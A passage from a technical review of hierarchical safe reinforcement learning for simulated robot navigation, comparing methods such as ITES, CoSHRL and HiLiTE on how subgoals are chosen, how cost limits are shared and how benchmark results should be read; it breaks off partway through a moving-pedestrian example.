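max(|V(s, s_g)|, |V(s_g, g)|)

where V(x, y) is the value of travelling from x to y with a reward of −1 per step, so |V| is roughly the number of steps. The best subgoal is the one whose longer leg is shortest, which puts it about halfway along the journey.

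The subgoal influences the safe policy through a second objective. Leaving the cost constraint aside, the safe policy maximises

Q(s, a, g) − α KL(π(·|s, g) ‖ π(·|s, s_g))

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the actions the policy would take towards the final goal with those it would take towards the subgoal, and α sets how strongly the first are pulled towards the second. A policy generally learns to reach nearby points before distant ones. On the wall map, it may already know how to drive to the end of the wall while its attempts to reach (0, 4) still run straight into the wall. The KL term makes its first moves towards (0, 4) more like those it would make towards the end of the wall. Over time, the policy learns to go round the wall without a subgoal.

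Neither formula measures whether a subgoal is safe. By path length alone, the best subgoal on the wall map is the tip of the wall at (3, 2), which is in the middle of the hazard zone. Each leg is then 3.6 metres long, compared with about 4.0 metres for (3.5, 2), which is half a metre beyond the tip and outside the zone. The longer leg is 5.1 metres for C, 6.6 for A and 6.8 for B. The objective therefore correctly ranks A and B last, but only because both points leave the robot with a long way round the wall.

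The subgoal policy learns safety from the safe policy's experience. It imitates states from the safe policy's replay buffer, giving more weight to those that score well on the objective. As the safe policy learns to keep away from walls, fewer of the states in its buffer lie near the tip, so the subgoal policy has fewer of them to imitate. The values V also come to reflect the longer routes a careful policy takes.

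This avoids the need for a cost model and a weight on subgoal safety, but gives looser protection. The buffer contains journeys from early in training, before the safe policy had learned to behave safely, and any hazardous steps the cost limit allows. ITES can learn that A is a bad subgoal because A is in a hazard zone, whereas SPEIS only becomes less likely to propose such a point. A poor subgoal does less damage in SPEIS, though, because it only biases the safe policy's training.

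SG-Safe, a 2026 successor from Gorbov and Panov, also has a subgoal policy that proposes intermediate goals and a safe policy that uses them to guide its exploration under a limit on cumulative cost. It needs no planning time once deployed, whereas Xiong and colleagues' Lyapunov-RRT, which combines a planner with a Lyapunov function, needed about 10 to 30 seconds of planning per episode when the two were compared.

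A planner can also provide safe intermediate targets without a trained subgoal policy. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that builds a graph of waypoints and prunes it with learned value functions. The planner can rule out an unsafe waypoint entirely, while training only makes a subgoal policy less likely to choose it. However, errors in the value functions can leave dangerous links in the graph.

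### Unsafe steps as training data

Gorbov and colleagues present ITES as a method for safe exploration, which means limiting harm while the agent is still learning. However, nothing limits harm before the two policies start to learn. In this first phase, the agent takes 30,000 random steps, the equivalent of 60 full-length episodes in the mazes, to collect labelled states for the cost model and movements for the world model. ITES then trains both models for 100 passes over the data.

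Random movement covers little ground, so after the first 30,000 steps in the C-shaped maze, the cost model recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states. Gorbov and colleagues say it performed competently after about 500,000 training steps. Until then, the subgoal policy could pick a point in an unrecognised hazard zone and still get credit for a safe choice. Visiting that point corrects the cost model, but only after the robot has incurred the cost. The cost critic likewise needs records of costly intervals, and SPEIS's safe policy has to experience cost before it can learn to avoid it.

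How much this matters depends on what the cost represents. If the cost is for entering a strip around an obstacle, a robot can enter the strip and learn from it without hitting anything, especially if the strip is wide. But the strip doesn't protect a robot that moves at random and crosses it quickly.

The first phase does not have to be random. The cost model needs only enough examples of safe and hazardous states, which an engineer could collect by driving the robot slowly by hand or by labelling positions on a map. Data for the world model is harder to collect this way, because the model has to predict the results of actions that a careful driver would never take. A simulator could provide examples of those actions if it matches the real robot closely enough.

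## Do safer subgoals cut violations without stopping the robot?

In the most direct comparison so far, safer subgoals reduced violations without stopping the robot. Gorbov and colleagues trained the same kind of two-level agent with and without safe subgoals in a simulated C-shaped maze. The agents reached the goal about equally often, but ITES, the version with safety terms at both levels, reportedly had 42% fewer cost violations. In a harder maze, however, ITES usually failed to reach the goal and still spent many steps in hazard zones.

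### Why a low cost can mislead

CUP, one of the flat methods whose robots stayed still in the C-shaped maze, had 6.8 hazardous steps per episode there, compared with 15.2 for ITES. By that measure alone, CUP would be the safest agent in the test, so the number of hazardous steps means little without the success rate.

Another group found the same problem with a simulated car that has to push an object. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), SafeQIL and VICRL had almost equal costs (57.2 and 55.8), but VICRL's reward fell to −9.05, which the paper counts as failing the task.

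One remedy is to count a success only when the agent reaches the goal safely. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports such a "safe goal rate" and warns against comparing it across layouts. If hazards block every route, even a perfect agent has a rate of zero.

An average cost can also hide a few very bad episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a standard Lagrangian agent on a simulated car for 1,200 episodes. The mean cost was 36.1, but only 20.8% of episodes went over the cost limit, and most of those (13.2% of all episodes) went over it more than fourfold.

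### Three long tasks

Gorbov and colleagues built three tasks for ITES. The two SafeAntMaze tasks put a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") in a maze shaped like a C or a W. Each step within a set distance of a wall has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. In the third task, SafePusher, a seven-jointed arm has 100 steps to push a cylinder to a target, and each step the cylinder spends in a hazard zone has a cost of 1.

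ITES was compared with six agents that have flat policies. PPOLAG and TD3LAG add a Lagrange multiplier to two standard learning algorithms. TD3L/R is TD3LAG with a curriculum that sets intermediate targets during training whenever the robot fails. CUP and FOCOPS approximate the cost constraint to make each policy update manageable, and SafeDreamer plans with a learned world model. The results are averages over five training runs, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices).

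| Agent | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | SafePusher (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88% success, cost 15.2 | 35%, cost 183 | 42%, cost 12.8 |
| TD3L/R | 38%, cost 83.6 | 5%, cost 154 | not reported |
| PPOLAG | 20%, cost 41.2 | 0%, cost 105 | 0%, cost 51.3 |
| TD3LAG | 13%, cost 133.5 | 0%, cost 128.7 | 5%, cost 54.7 |
| FOCOPS | 0%, cost 19.4 | 0%, cost 141 | 0%, cost 55.8 |
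| SafeDreamer | 0%, cost 13 | 0%, cost 216.3 | 0%, cost 6.7 |
| CUP | 0%, cost 6.8 | 0%, cost 103.5 | 1%, cost 46.1 |

ITES has the highest success rate in every task, and its average cost is always within the limit. In the C-shaped maze, ITES takes about 17 hazardous steps per successful episode, compared with about 220 for TD3L/R. In the W-shaped maze, ITES takes about 520.

Gorbov and colleagues attribute the flat agents' failures to a reward for straight-line progress, which discourages detours. The curriculum's results fit this explanation, since intermediate targets raised TD3LAG's success in the C-shaped maze from 13% to 38% and reduced its cost.

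Flat agents that rarely succeeded were not always safe, though. In the W-shaped maze, they hardly ever reached the goal but still averaged between 103 and 216 hazardous steps. They may have stopped inside the hazard zone, where a motionless robot incurs cost at every step. In SafePusher, all the flat agents except SafeDreamer exceeded the limit while almost never succeeding.

Other groups have also found that flat policies struggle under safety constraints. Pankayaraj and Varakantham report that existing constrained methods do poorly when episodes are long or rewards are sparse. In *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a constrained hierarchy maintained its performance in simulated scenarios where a flat policy's performance deteriorated. These groups were all proposing their own hierarchical methods, so none was neutral, but they reached similar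 conclusions using different methods.

### How much do the safety terms add?

The table compares a hierarchical agent with flat ones, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from safer subgoals and how much from having subgoals at all. HRAC is a better comparison for that because it has the same two levels as ITES but no safety terms. Gorbov and colleagues also added a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's subgoal policy to make a version called HRAC-LAG.

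All three agents succeeded in 89% to 93% of episodes in the C-shaped maze, according to the paper's text, though its table gives 88% for ITES. The high success rate therefore comes from the hierarchy, and the safety terms did not noticeably reduce it. In SafePusher, success was 18% higher with ITES than with HRAC. Gorbov and colleagues suggest that the cost signal also helps guide the arm towards its task.

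The 42% reduction in cost violations is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the comparison is with HRAC or HRAC-LAG, or whether the figure refers to final cost or violations during training. If it refers to final cost, the comparison agent averaged about 26 hazardous steps, just over the limit of 25.

Comparing ITES with HRAC-LAG is also an imperfect test of subgoal safety, because ITES adds both a cost model for subgoals and imagined rollouts for the controller. The paper's account of HRAC-LAG is inconsistent too. It describes the multiplier as an addition to the subgoal policy, but attributes the agent's higher cost to noisy estimates from a cost critic that the paper's notation assigns to the controller.

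Gorbov and colleagues say they built this baseline because the literature had no other fully trainable method that combined safe learning with a hierarchy. Pankayaraj and Varakantham's hierarchical method, which enforces a cost constraint during learning, looks like a natural competitor. So does Lu and colleagues' method, although its upper level searches for a route instead of learning a policy. Either would have been harder for ITES to beat than a robot that stands still.

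### Safety at one level only

Gorbov and colleagues also removed the safety terms from one level at a time in the C-shaped maze. They measured final cost and the cost rate, which is total cost divided by total environment steps and so includes violations during training.

Adding safety constraints to the subgoal policy substantially reduced both measures. Constraining the controller as well reduced cost further and made the results less variable. These results are the best evidence that safer subgoals provide a benefit that a safer controller does not, and they are consistent with the case of subgoal A on the wall map.

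The test covers only one maze, and the paper describes the differences in words and learning curves without giving their size. ITES also constrains its controller only with a soft penalty. A safety filter that blocks dangerous actions would leave less for the subgoal policy to prevent, so the result does not show that subgoals matter more than controllers in general. The *OASIS* experiments of Hajizadeh and colleagues complement this test because their controller had hard constraints.

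In a separate test, Gorbov and colleagues removed the subgoal policy's cost critic, which is meant to discourage safe but unreachable subgoals. They ran the test on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task whose hazard zones can't block the robot as a wall would, because it can drive across them. The test therefore can't show whether the critic solves the problem of unreachable subgoals.

### Shorter tasks in Safety Gym

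In Safety Gym tasks such as PointGoal1, the best policies reach a goal within about 100 to 200 steps. The robot detects hazards with 16 range readings. CarGoal1 replaces the point robot with a car that is harder to steer. A sparse version of PointGoal1 gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing for getting closer. Gorbov and colleagues set a cost limit of 40 for all three tasks.

| Agent | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | Sparse PointGoal1 |
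|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | reward 19.6, cost 32.8 | 18.3, cost 21.7 | 8.6, cost 33.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0, cost 33.7 | 15.2, cost 31.7 | 7.6, cost 22.9 |
| PPOLAG | 13.0, cost 25.8 | 13.3, cost 21.7 | 6.9, cost 32.6 |
| CUP | 14.4, cost 19.0 | 6.1, cost 36.1 | 1.8, cost 12.9 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0, cost 10.3 | 6.6, cost 0 | 0.5, cost 3.2 |
| TD3LAG | 15.8, cost 56.2 | 8.2, cost 53.7 | 0.1, cost 64.7 |

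ITES earns the most reward in each task and meets the limit, but SafeDreamer always has a lower cost. In CarGoal1, it earns a reward of 6.6 without any hazardous steps. If the limit were zero, SafeDreamer would be the only agent in the table to meet it. In the sparse task, ITES earns 13% more reward than FOCOPS, but its cost is 46% higher. Whether the extra reward justifies the higher cost depends on how much harm a hazardous step does.

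The flat agents do much better here than in the mazes. Several earn a good part of ITES's reward within the same limit, so a hierarchy appears to help less on shorter journeys.

Gorbov and colleagues also compared ITES with Safe HIRO, the hierarchical agent with a safety layer in its controller, on CarRun, a task in which a simulated car drives straight ahead between two boundaries. ITES earned more reward (750.1 versus 216), but Safe HIRO was safer on the task's safety measure (−480 versus −228.7, where lower is safer). This measure can be negative because it is based on the car's speed and distance from the boundaries, not on a count of hazardous steps.

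Safe HIRO kept a larger safety margin than ITES but earned less than a third of the reward. ITES reportedly never entered the hazard zone, so its smaller margin does not indicate violations. Safe HIRO could also use the distance to the walls as a training signal, while ITES did not. The paper does not report how much the results of this comparison varied across training runs, and driving straight ahead does little to test subgoal selection.

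### Did every training run meet the limit?

The ITES preprint's results for the C-shaped maze don't support its abstract's claim that the agent met its safety limit consistently across seeds. The reported cost is 15.2 ± 17.3, so one standard deviation above the average is 32.5, well over the limit of 25.

If 17.3 is the standard deviation of the five runs' average costs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 that average 15.2 can have a standard deviation of at most about 13.7. For example, costs of 6, 6, 8, 10 and 46 would match the reported figures.

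Alternatively, 17.3 could be the spread over individual test episodes, as some other figures in the same table seem to be. CUP's cost is 6.8 ± 22.4, but because costs can't be negative, five runs with that average could have a standard deviation of at most 15.2. The table appears to mix the two kinds of spread, though, because ITES's success rate of 0.88 ± 0.01 looks like a spread over runs. Single episodes that either succeed or fail would vary far more.

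If 17.3 does refer to episodes, some episodes exceeded 25 hazardous steps, which a limit on expected cost allows. The table does not show whether every run complied. The abstract of the journal version claims only that mean costs stayed below the limits, which the published averages support.

Five runs are also few for judging small differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per game found false improvements more than half the time. The gap between 88% success and zero is much too large to be due to chance, but the 42% reduction in cost violations could be, especially if the 17.3 reflects how much individual runs varied.

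### How strict is a limit of 200?

In the W-shaped maze, ITES has an average cost of 183, which is within the limit of 200. An episode has at most 500 steps, so the robot spends the equivalent of 37% of a full episode in the hazard zone, and it reaches the goal only 35% of the time. The limit is eight times as high as in the C-shaped maze, and the paper does not explain why.

Varying the limit between tasks can be justified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a uniform limit of 20 on several robot tasks. On two of them, pushing an object and pressing buttons, every method's reward fell to near zero, so the test could no longer be used to compare the methods. The W-shaped maze may have the same problem if its corridors are so narrow that every route passes close to a wall.

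But a limit that makes a test informative does not necessarily make the robot safe. The robot's safety depends largely on how far the hazard zone extends from the wall, which the paper does not specify. In a wide zone, the robot could take all 183 hazardous steps at a comfortable distance from the wall, while in a narrow one it could be scraping along the wall for much of the episode.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a much stricter standard, evaluating its baselines with a cost limit of zero. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe learning, lets researchers adjust the limit to make a task harder or easier. Testing ITES at several limits would show how quickly its success falls as the limit tightens. Publishing the lowest cost of any known route to the goal would also help, because a cost of 183 is close to a minimum of 150 but far above a minimum of 10.

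### Has the cost model memorised the maze?

The main text of the ITES paper describes the cost model as relying on local observations of obstacles. This description can't apply to the mazes, because the ant does not observe the walls.

Coordinates are enough for the cost model in a maze that never changes. But if someone moved a wall, the coordinates would stay the same, so the model would keep classifying newly dangerous places as safe until the robot collected new data there.

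The maze results don't include a test of this kind. Gorbov and colleagues checked the cost model's accuracy on 30,000 random steps, but those steps came from the same C-shaped maze. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes a more demanding procedure, in which the hazardous areas change during the experiment and the researchers freeze the agent's networks while measuring its performance.

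The Safety Gym results are more encouraging on this point because the robot there can detect hazards as it approaches them. The cost model can learn that a short measured distance means danger, and that rule could carry over to a new layout. But ITES has its greatest advantage on the tasks where it may have learned only a single map.

### Evidence beyond ITES

Gorbov and Panov report similar gains for SG-Safe, the successor to SPEIS. On Safety Gym, SG-Safe reached the goal in 87% of episodes and collided in 3%. The best flat safe-learning agent reached it in 40% and collided in 5%. If no episode counts as both a success and a collision, 55% of the flat agent's episodes ended in neither, compared with 10% of SG-Safe's. The collision rates were close, so SG-Safe's main gain was in reaching the goal more often.

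On POLAMP, a simulated driving task, SG-Safe succeeded in 90% of episodes and collided in 3%. No flat agent succeeded in more than 36%. Lyapunov-RRT, the planner-based method of Xiong and colleagues, succeeded in 34% and collided in 51%, even though it had complete information about the environment. In its designers' tests, which used different robots and maps, it reached the goal in more than 90% of episodes. The different tasks may explain some of the gap, but methods also often do worse when the developers of a competing method set them up.

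That makes independent tests valuable, but there seem to be none yet for ITES. SG-Safe isn't independent, since both of its designers also worked on ITES. All the published results for the two agents come from simulation, and Gorbov and colleagues leave real robots to future work. A replication in simulation would take fairly little time or computing power, because their code is public and training ITES in the ant maze took 24 hours on an ordinary graphics card, a third of the time SafeDreamer needed.

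## How can many subgoals share one safety limit?

Many subgoals can share one safety limit if the agent considers the total safety cost of the full sequence before it commits to the next subgoal. Subgoals that are each acceptable alone can together exceed the limit. Lu and colleagues use a planner that keeps a running total, while Pankayaraj and Varakantham train a subgoal policy that also accounts for the cost already incurred. Both methods rely on learned predictions of cost, so the real total can still exceed the limit.

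### Three legs that each pass

Suppose a journey has three legs with expected costs of 10, 9 and 8, and the cost limit for the whole episode is 25. Each leg is well under the limit, but their total expected cost is 27.

The planner in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* would allow this journey, because it prunes links based on their individual predicted costs and does not limit the total. With a cutoff of 12, it would keep all three legs. Pruning can still reduce cost. On the hardest 2D problems with one robot, the average cost was 3.09, compared with 4.05 for a similar planner that ignored cost, although a safer controller may account for part of the difference.

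ITES comes closer, because its cost critic predicts the cost over the rest of the episode. However, Gorbov and colleagues compare that prediction with the full limit at every decision, without subtracting the cost the robot has already accumulated.

| Decision | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Is future cost within 25? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before leg 1 | 0 | 27 | No | 27 |
| Before leg 2 | 10 | 17 | Yes | 27 |
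| Before leg 3 | 19 | 8 | Yes | 27 |

For a limit on expected cost, checking the first row is enough in principle, because the prediction at the start covers the whole journey. But the Lagrange multiplier λ has to be updated from that row. If the update instead averages over decisions from all parts of the journey, as training on stored experience normally does, the average prediction is only 17.3, and λ falls even though the journey exceeds the limit. This flaw caused no visible trouble in ITES's experiments, perhaps because the other safety terms do not depend on λ.

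Past cost matters more if the designer wants every episode to stay within the limit. Suppose the first leg costs 0 in half of all episodes and 20 in the other half. The robot can finish by a short route that costs 15 or a long one that costs 0. If it always takes the short route, its totals are 15 and 35, which average 25 and satisfy the constraint. A robot that keeps track of its accumulated cost can take the short route only when the first leg cost 0. Its totals are then 15 and 20, so it never exceeds 25.

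For many subgoals to share one safety limit, the policy needs the running total or the remaining budget as an input. Lu and colleagues mention Sauté RL, a flat method from 2022 that works this way, but object that it controls only the worst case and cannot handle several constraints at once.

### Why not give each leg a share?

The subgoal policy could divide the limit and send the controller a share with each subgoal. Lu and colleagues argue that this is hard when both levels learn. The subgoal policy has to keep the total of the shares within the limit, even though it sets each share before it has chosen the later subgoals. The controller has to perform well under any share it receives. With a share of 10 it might drive straight past a hazard, while with a share of 2 it would need a wide detour to reach the same subgoal.

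They conclude that existing results in constrained reinforcement learning provide neither ability. This is their judgement of the methods available in 2024, and they do not prove that providing these abilities is impossible.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham had raised similar objections a year earlier. Cost is a continuous number, so there are infinitely many combinations of subgoal and share to learn. A controller with a tight share may also stop short of its subgoal to save cost, as the penalised controller did in front of the wall. A division that is neither too strict nor too loose is also hard to find. Dividing a limit of 25 equally among three legs would give each about 8.3. If the first leg can't cost less than 10, a detour reduces the second from 9 to 5, and the third costs 8, the journey can meet the limit with a total of 23. Equal shares would still rule it out because the first leg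 exceeds its share.

A planner can correct a bad division of the risk limit while it plans. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) divides one limit on total risk among several robots. When a robot can't find a route within its share, one version of the planner transfers unused risk from the others and searches again. If two robots start with 15 each, and one needs 20 while the other needs only 5, the planner can transfer 5 to the first. It can do this because it searches a graph with a predicted risk on every link, so it can calculate the least risk each robot needs. A subgoal policy that picks one point at a time doesn't have this minimum for the legs ahead.

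### Searching over learned distances

Lu and colleagues replace the learned subgoal policy with a search, so they don't have to divide the limit among subgoals. They build on SoRB, which *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) introduced for long journeys without a safety cost. As in SPEIS, the reward is −1 per step, so the value function measures distance in steps.

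SoRB uses past observations from the replay buffer as possible waypoints. It links those that are close together according to the value function and finds the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm. The controller then heads for one waypoint at a time.

In a simulated house, a robot that observed only images reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success rate of earlier methods fell quickly with distance. In 22 houses it had not trained in, the robot reached 40% of goals 20 steps away, while the same controller without the search reached almost none.

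However, because the search looks for the shortest route, it tends to pick links that the network wrongly predicts to be short. Eysenbach and colleagues call such a link a "wormhole", and one can be enough to produce an impossible route. On the wall map, if the network predicts that two points on opposite sides of the wall are two steps apart, the shortest route to the final goal goes straight through the wall. The team combined the predictions of several networks to make these errors rarer, which raised success by 10% to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

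This kind of planning is still in use. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both choose waypoints by searching for the shortest path through a graph of states.

### Adding up cost along the route

Lu and colleagues call their method CoSHRL, for Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning. It adds a prediction of cost to the prediction of distance, and works as follows:

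1. The controller practises moving between random pairs of nearby points, again with a reward of −1 per step. It makes no attempt to avoid cost, but a separate network learns how likely each possible cost is on each trip.
2. To plan a journey, the search starts a tree at the robot's position and repeatedly samples a new point close to the tree.
3. For each nearby node that could lead to the new point, the search adds up the predicted costs of all the legs back to the start, including the new one. If the total breaks the limit, it rejects the link.
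4. From the links that pass, it keeps the one that gives the shortest route from the start. It also reconnects older nodes through the new point if that shortens their routes and passes the same check.
5. When a branch comes near the goal, the search saves the route and carries on looking for a shorter one. After a fixed number of rounds (1,000 in one maze test), the controller follows the waypoints of the best route.

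The search is a version of RRT*, which extends the RRT planner in Xiong and colleagues' Lyapunov method by reconnecting branches in this way.

In the example with three legs, the running total goes from 10 to 19 to 27, which exceeds the limit of 25, so the search rejects the last leg. It must then find a final leg that adds at most 6, or a way to begin that adds less. No leg has a fixed share of the limit, so a leg that uses more leaves less for the others.

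The limit appears only in step 3. The controller's behaviour and the predicted costs do not depend on it, so a designer can lower the limit from 10 to 4 and rerun the search without retraining anything. ITES, by contrast, learns its policies and λ for one limit.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the controller does not account for hazards. On the leg from C to D, it would cut the corner at the end of the wall whatever the safety limit. The search can prevent this only by choosing a different route, such as one with an extra waypoint further from the wall.

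### Limiting the worst outcomes

Suppose a path costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 10, so it passes a limit of 25, even though one journey in ten costs four times the limit.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of journeys, where the designer sets α. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of journeys on this path all cost 100, so the CVaR is 100. At α = 0.2, half of the worst journeys cost 100 and half cost nothing, so the CVaR is 50. At α = 1, CVaR covers every journey and equals the expected cost of 10. The path meets a CVaR limit of 25 only if α is at least 0.4.

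Lu and colleagues first define value at risk (VaR) as the smallest number that costs exceed with probability at most α. They then define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR. At α = 0.05 this also gives 100. But at α = 0.2 VaR is 0, so the formula averages over every journey and gives 10 instead of 50. The formula is guaranteed to match the average of the worst fraction only when costs vary smoothly, and CoSHRL's networks predict a fixed set of separate values. When reporting their experiments, Lu and colleagues describe CVaR as the average of the worst fraction, but a designer who coded the formula as printed could underestimate the risk.

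The CVaR of a route is not the sum of the CVaRs of its legs, so the controller has to learn whole cost distributions. Suppose a route has two independent legs, each with a 10% chance of incurring a safety cost of 100. At α = 0.05, each leg has a CVaR of 100. Both legs incur the cost on 1% of journeys, and exactly one does on 18%. The worst 5% of journeys therefore consist of 1% with a total cost of 200 and 4% with a total cost of 100. Their average, 120, is the route's CVaR, whereas the legs' CVaRs sum to 200.

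CoSHRL performs this calculation with a convolution, the standard way to find the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. The calculation is wrong if the same problem can affect both legs, such as a wet floor throughout the building. If both legs always go wrong together, the true CVaR is 200, and under a limit of 150 the search would accept a route it should reject.

### Did the robot keep to its limits?

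Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze with walls and two hazardous areas, where each step in a hazard added 1 to the safety cost. They also built a test in ViZDoom, a video game environment, where the agent had only a first-person view and the middle of the map was hazardous. Each figure below comes from about 100 runs.

| Test | Cost limit | Runs that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4 | 4% |
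| Maze | 7 | 6% |
| Maze | 10 | 6% |
| ViZDoom | 0 | 2% |
| ViZDoom | 4 | 4% |
| ViZDoom | 8 | 5% |

The robot reached its goal in nearly all of the maze runs and in more than 95% of the ViZDoom runs, without retraining when the limit changed. In ViZDoom, it also took shorter routes when the limit was higher, so the limit did affect its choices. The paper reports the share of runs that exceeded the limit, but its text does not report by how much.

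In another version of the maze, each step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2 at random. Here the search limited CVaR to 10 at three different levels:

| Level α | Measured CVaR at that level (limit 10) | Runs that cost more than 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |

A stricter level reduced the number of high-cost runs and barely lengthened the route. SoRB, which has no constraint, exceeded a cost of 10 in 30.5% of runs. Its average cost was 8.06, so it would still have met a limit of 10 on expected cost.

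At α = 0.1, which is meant to guard against the rarest and highest-cost journeys, CoSHRL exceeded its limit by about a fifth. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarse set of possible costs, which is cut off at the high end. The figure is also imprecise because, with 100 runs, it averages only ten journeys.

The comparison with other safe agents is less informative. Two flat methods with cost constraints, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, reached the goal in almost no maze runs, much like the flat agents in ITES's mazes. The tests show that a search helps on long journeys, but they don't show whether it is better than constraining the subgoal policy directly, because they did not include a learned subgoal policy with a cost constraint.

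### What the guarantee depends on

Lu and colleagues prove that their search never returns a route over the limit, and that with enough samples it almost certainly finds the best route within it. The proof is about predicted cost, so it applies to the real robot only if the predictions are accurate and the controller travels between waypoints as expected.

The search selects for errors in the predictions, just as SoRB's search finds wormholes, so the errors do not cancel out. A route that costs 12 passes a limit of 10 if the network predicts 9. Among many candidate links, short ones with underestimated costs are the most likely to end up in the final route. Each step in a hazard in the first maze always cost exactly 1, so the runs over the limit there are hard to explain without prediction errors, unless the controller's path varied. Lu and colleagues suggest that prediction errors may grow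 as a route spends longer in a hazard.

They also assume that the controller nearly always reaches its waypoint, arguing that it will get there eventually even if failed actions add extra steps. This assumption is reasonable for reaching the goal but less so for limiting cost, because three extra steps in a hazard add 3 to the total. One remedy would be to search again during the journey, subtracting the cost already incurred from the limit. This would be easy to add to CoSHRL, since a new limit needs no retraining.

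Even with perfect predictions, the search can discard a route it needs, because each node in the tree keeps only one route back to the start, the shortest that passes the check. Suppose the safety limit is 25 units and two routes lead to a doorway. The short one uses 20 units, the long one uses none, and the rest of the journey uses 10. Only the long route leaves enough for the rest, but the short route also passes the check at the doorway, so the tree keeps the short one. The search then rejects every continuation to the goal, unless it had already found the goal by the long route. This example seems to conflict with the claim that the search eventually finds the best route.

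Parimi and Williams avoid this problem by storing the accumulated risk along with the position. Their search discards a route to a node only if another route there is at least as short and at least as safe, so it would keep both routes to the doorway. As a result, it has to store and compare more routes.

### Tracking the cost already incurred

Pankayaraj and Varakantham keep a learned policy at the upper level. Their method, HiLiTE, relies on backward value functions, which Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, introduced for flat policies. Unlike an ordinary cost critic, a backward value function estimates the cost that the agent has already incurred when it reaches a state. If B is the backward estimate, F the forward one and c(s) the cost of the present state, the constraint at each state is

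B(s) + F(s) − c(s) ≤ d

Both estimates include the cost of the present state, so the formula subtracts it once. In the journey with three legs, B is about 19 before the last leg, which leaves about 6 within the limit. The policy therefore has to reject a leg with a cost of 8. With a critic that estimates only future cost, the policy would have accepted that leg.

The agent can learn B from the same recorded journeys as F. It moves the estimate for each state towards that state's cost plus the estimate for the state before it.

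B is an average over all the journeys that lead to a state, not a record of the current one. In the earlier example, the first leg cost either 0 or 20, so B is 10 afterwards either way. The policy adds 15 for the short route, gets 25, which is exactly the limit, and takes that route. Half of its journeys still cost 35. Backward values therefore help enforce a limit on expected cost, but they do not keep each episode within it.

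Satija and colleagues prove that if a policy meets the limit, the next version will too, provided that the update is small enough. The largest permitted change in the action probabilities at any state is

(d − present expected cost) / (2 c_max T²)

where c_max is the highest cost of one step and T the length of the episode. With a limit of 25, an expected cost of 15, a maximum cost of 1 and 500 steps, this comes to 0.00002. A practical agent would hardly learn at that rate. The theorem also offers nothing to an agent that starts out over the limit.

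HiLiTE applies the constraint only at the upper level, so it doesn't need to divide the limit among subgoals. The controller learns to reach each subgoal at low safety cost. It gets a reward only on arrival, minus a weighted estimate of the cost on the way. A reward for getting closer, which most of the agents above use, could have encouraged it to stop short of a high-cost subgoal.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that each level settles into a single long-run distribution of states, so ordinary recorded trajectories can train the backward values at the upper level. This needed proof because an upper-level decision can last for a varying number of steps. The proof assumes that every attempt at a subgoal ends after finitely many steps and that the distribution of states where the controller starts its attempts stays the same. In practice, that distribution shifts as the subgoal policy learns.

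For safety, they rely on the earlier guarantee for flat policies, but it does not carry over easily to two levels that learn together. When the controller changes, the cost of every subgoal can change, so keeping updates to the subgoal policy small is not enough to keep the total cost within the limit.

HiLiTE was tested in small simulated worlds where each step onto a pit or puddle counted 10 toward the safety limit. In a map of four rooms with a limit of 30, the flat version of the backward method and a flat Lyapunov method both exceeded the limit. HiLiTE earned as much reward as a hierarchical agent with no constraint. In a grid where the agent earned 5,000 points for reaching the goal with a key and 1,000 without it, the flat methods stayed within limits of 60 and 90 but earned much less than HiLiTE.

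The most useful comparison is with the flat backward method, which uses the same kind of constraint without a hierarchy. The results suggest that dividing the task makes it easier to learn under such a constraint. However, HiLiTE's upper level only had to choose subgoals from a few marked places in these worlds, three or seven of them in the grid. ITES has to pick a point anywhere in a continuous space, where estimates of past and future cost must cover far more cases.

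## What changes when obstacles move or are only partly seen?

When obstacles move, a subgoal is safe only at certain times, so it matters how long the agent commits to it. An agent that can choose again early, or can specify when to arrive, has ways to avoid a danger that appears after it picks the subgoal. When obstacles are hidden, a cost model can at best estimate how often similar places are dangerous, so a cautious agent should choose subgoals on floor it can already see and slow down near blind corners.

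### A pedestrian crosses the path

In this example, the robot crosses an open floor with no walls. It still covers 0.5 metres per step, and each step now lasts half a second, so it moves at 1 metre per second. With k = 10, each subgoal lasts 5 seconds. The robot starts at (0, 0) and picks the subgoal (4, 0). A pedestrian at (4, −4) is walking at the same speed towards (4, 4), and the hazard zone is everything within 0.8 metres of the pedestrian.

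| Time (seconds) | Robot | Pedestrian | Distance between them (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −4) | 5.7 |
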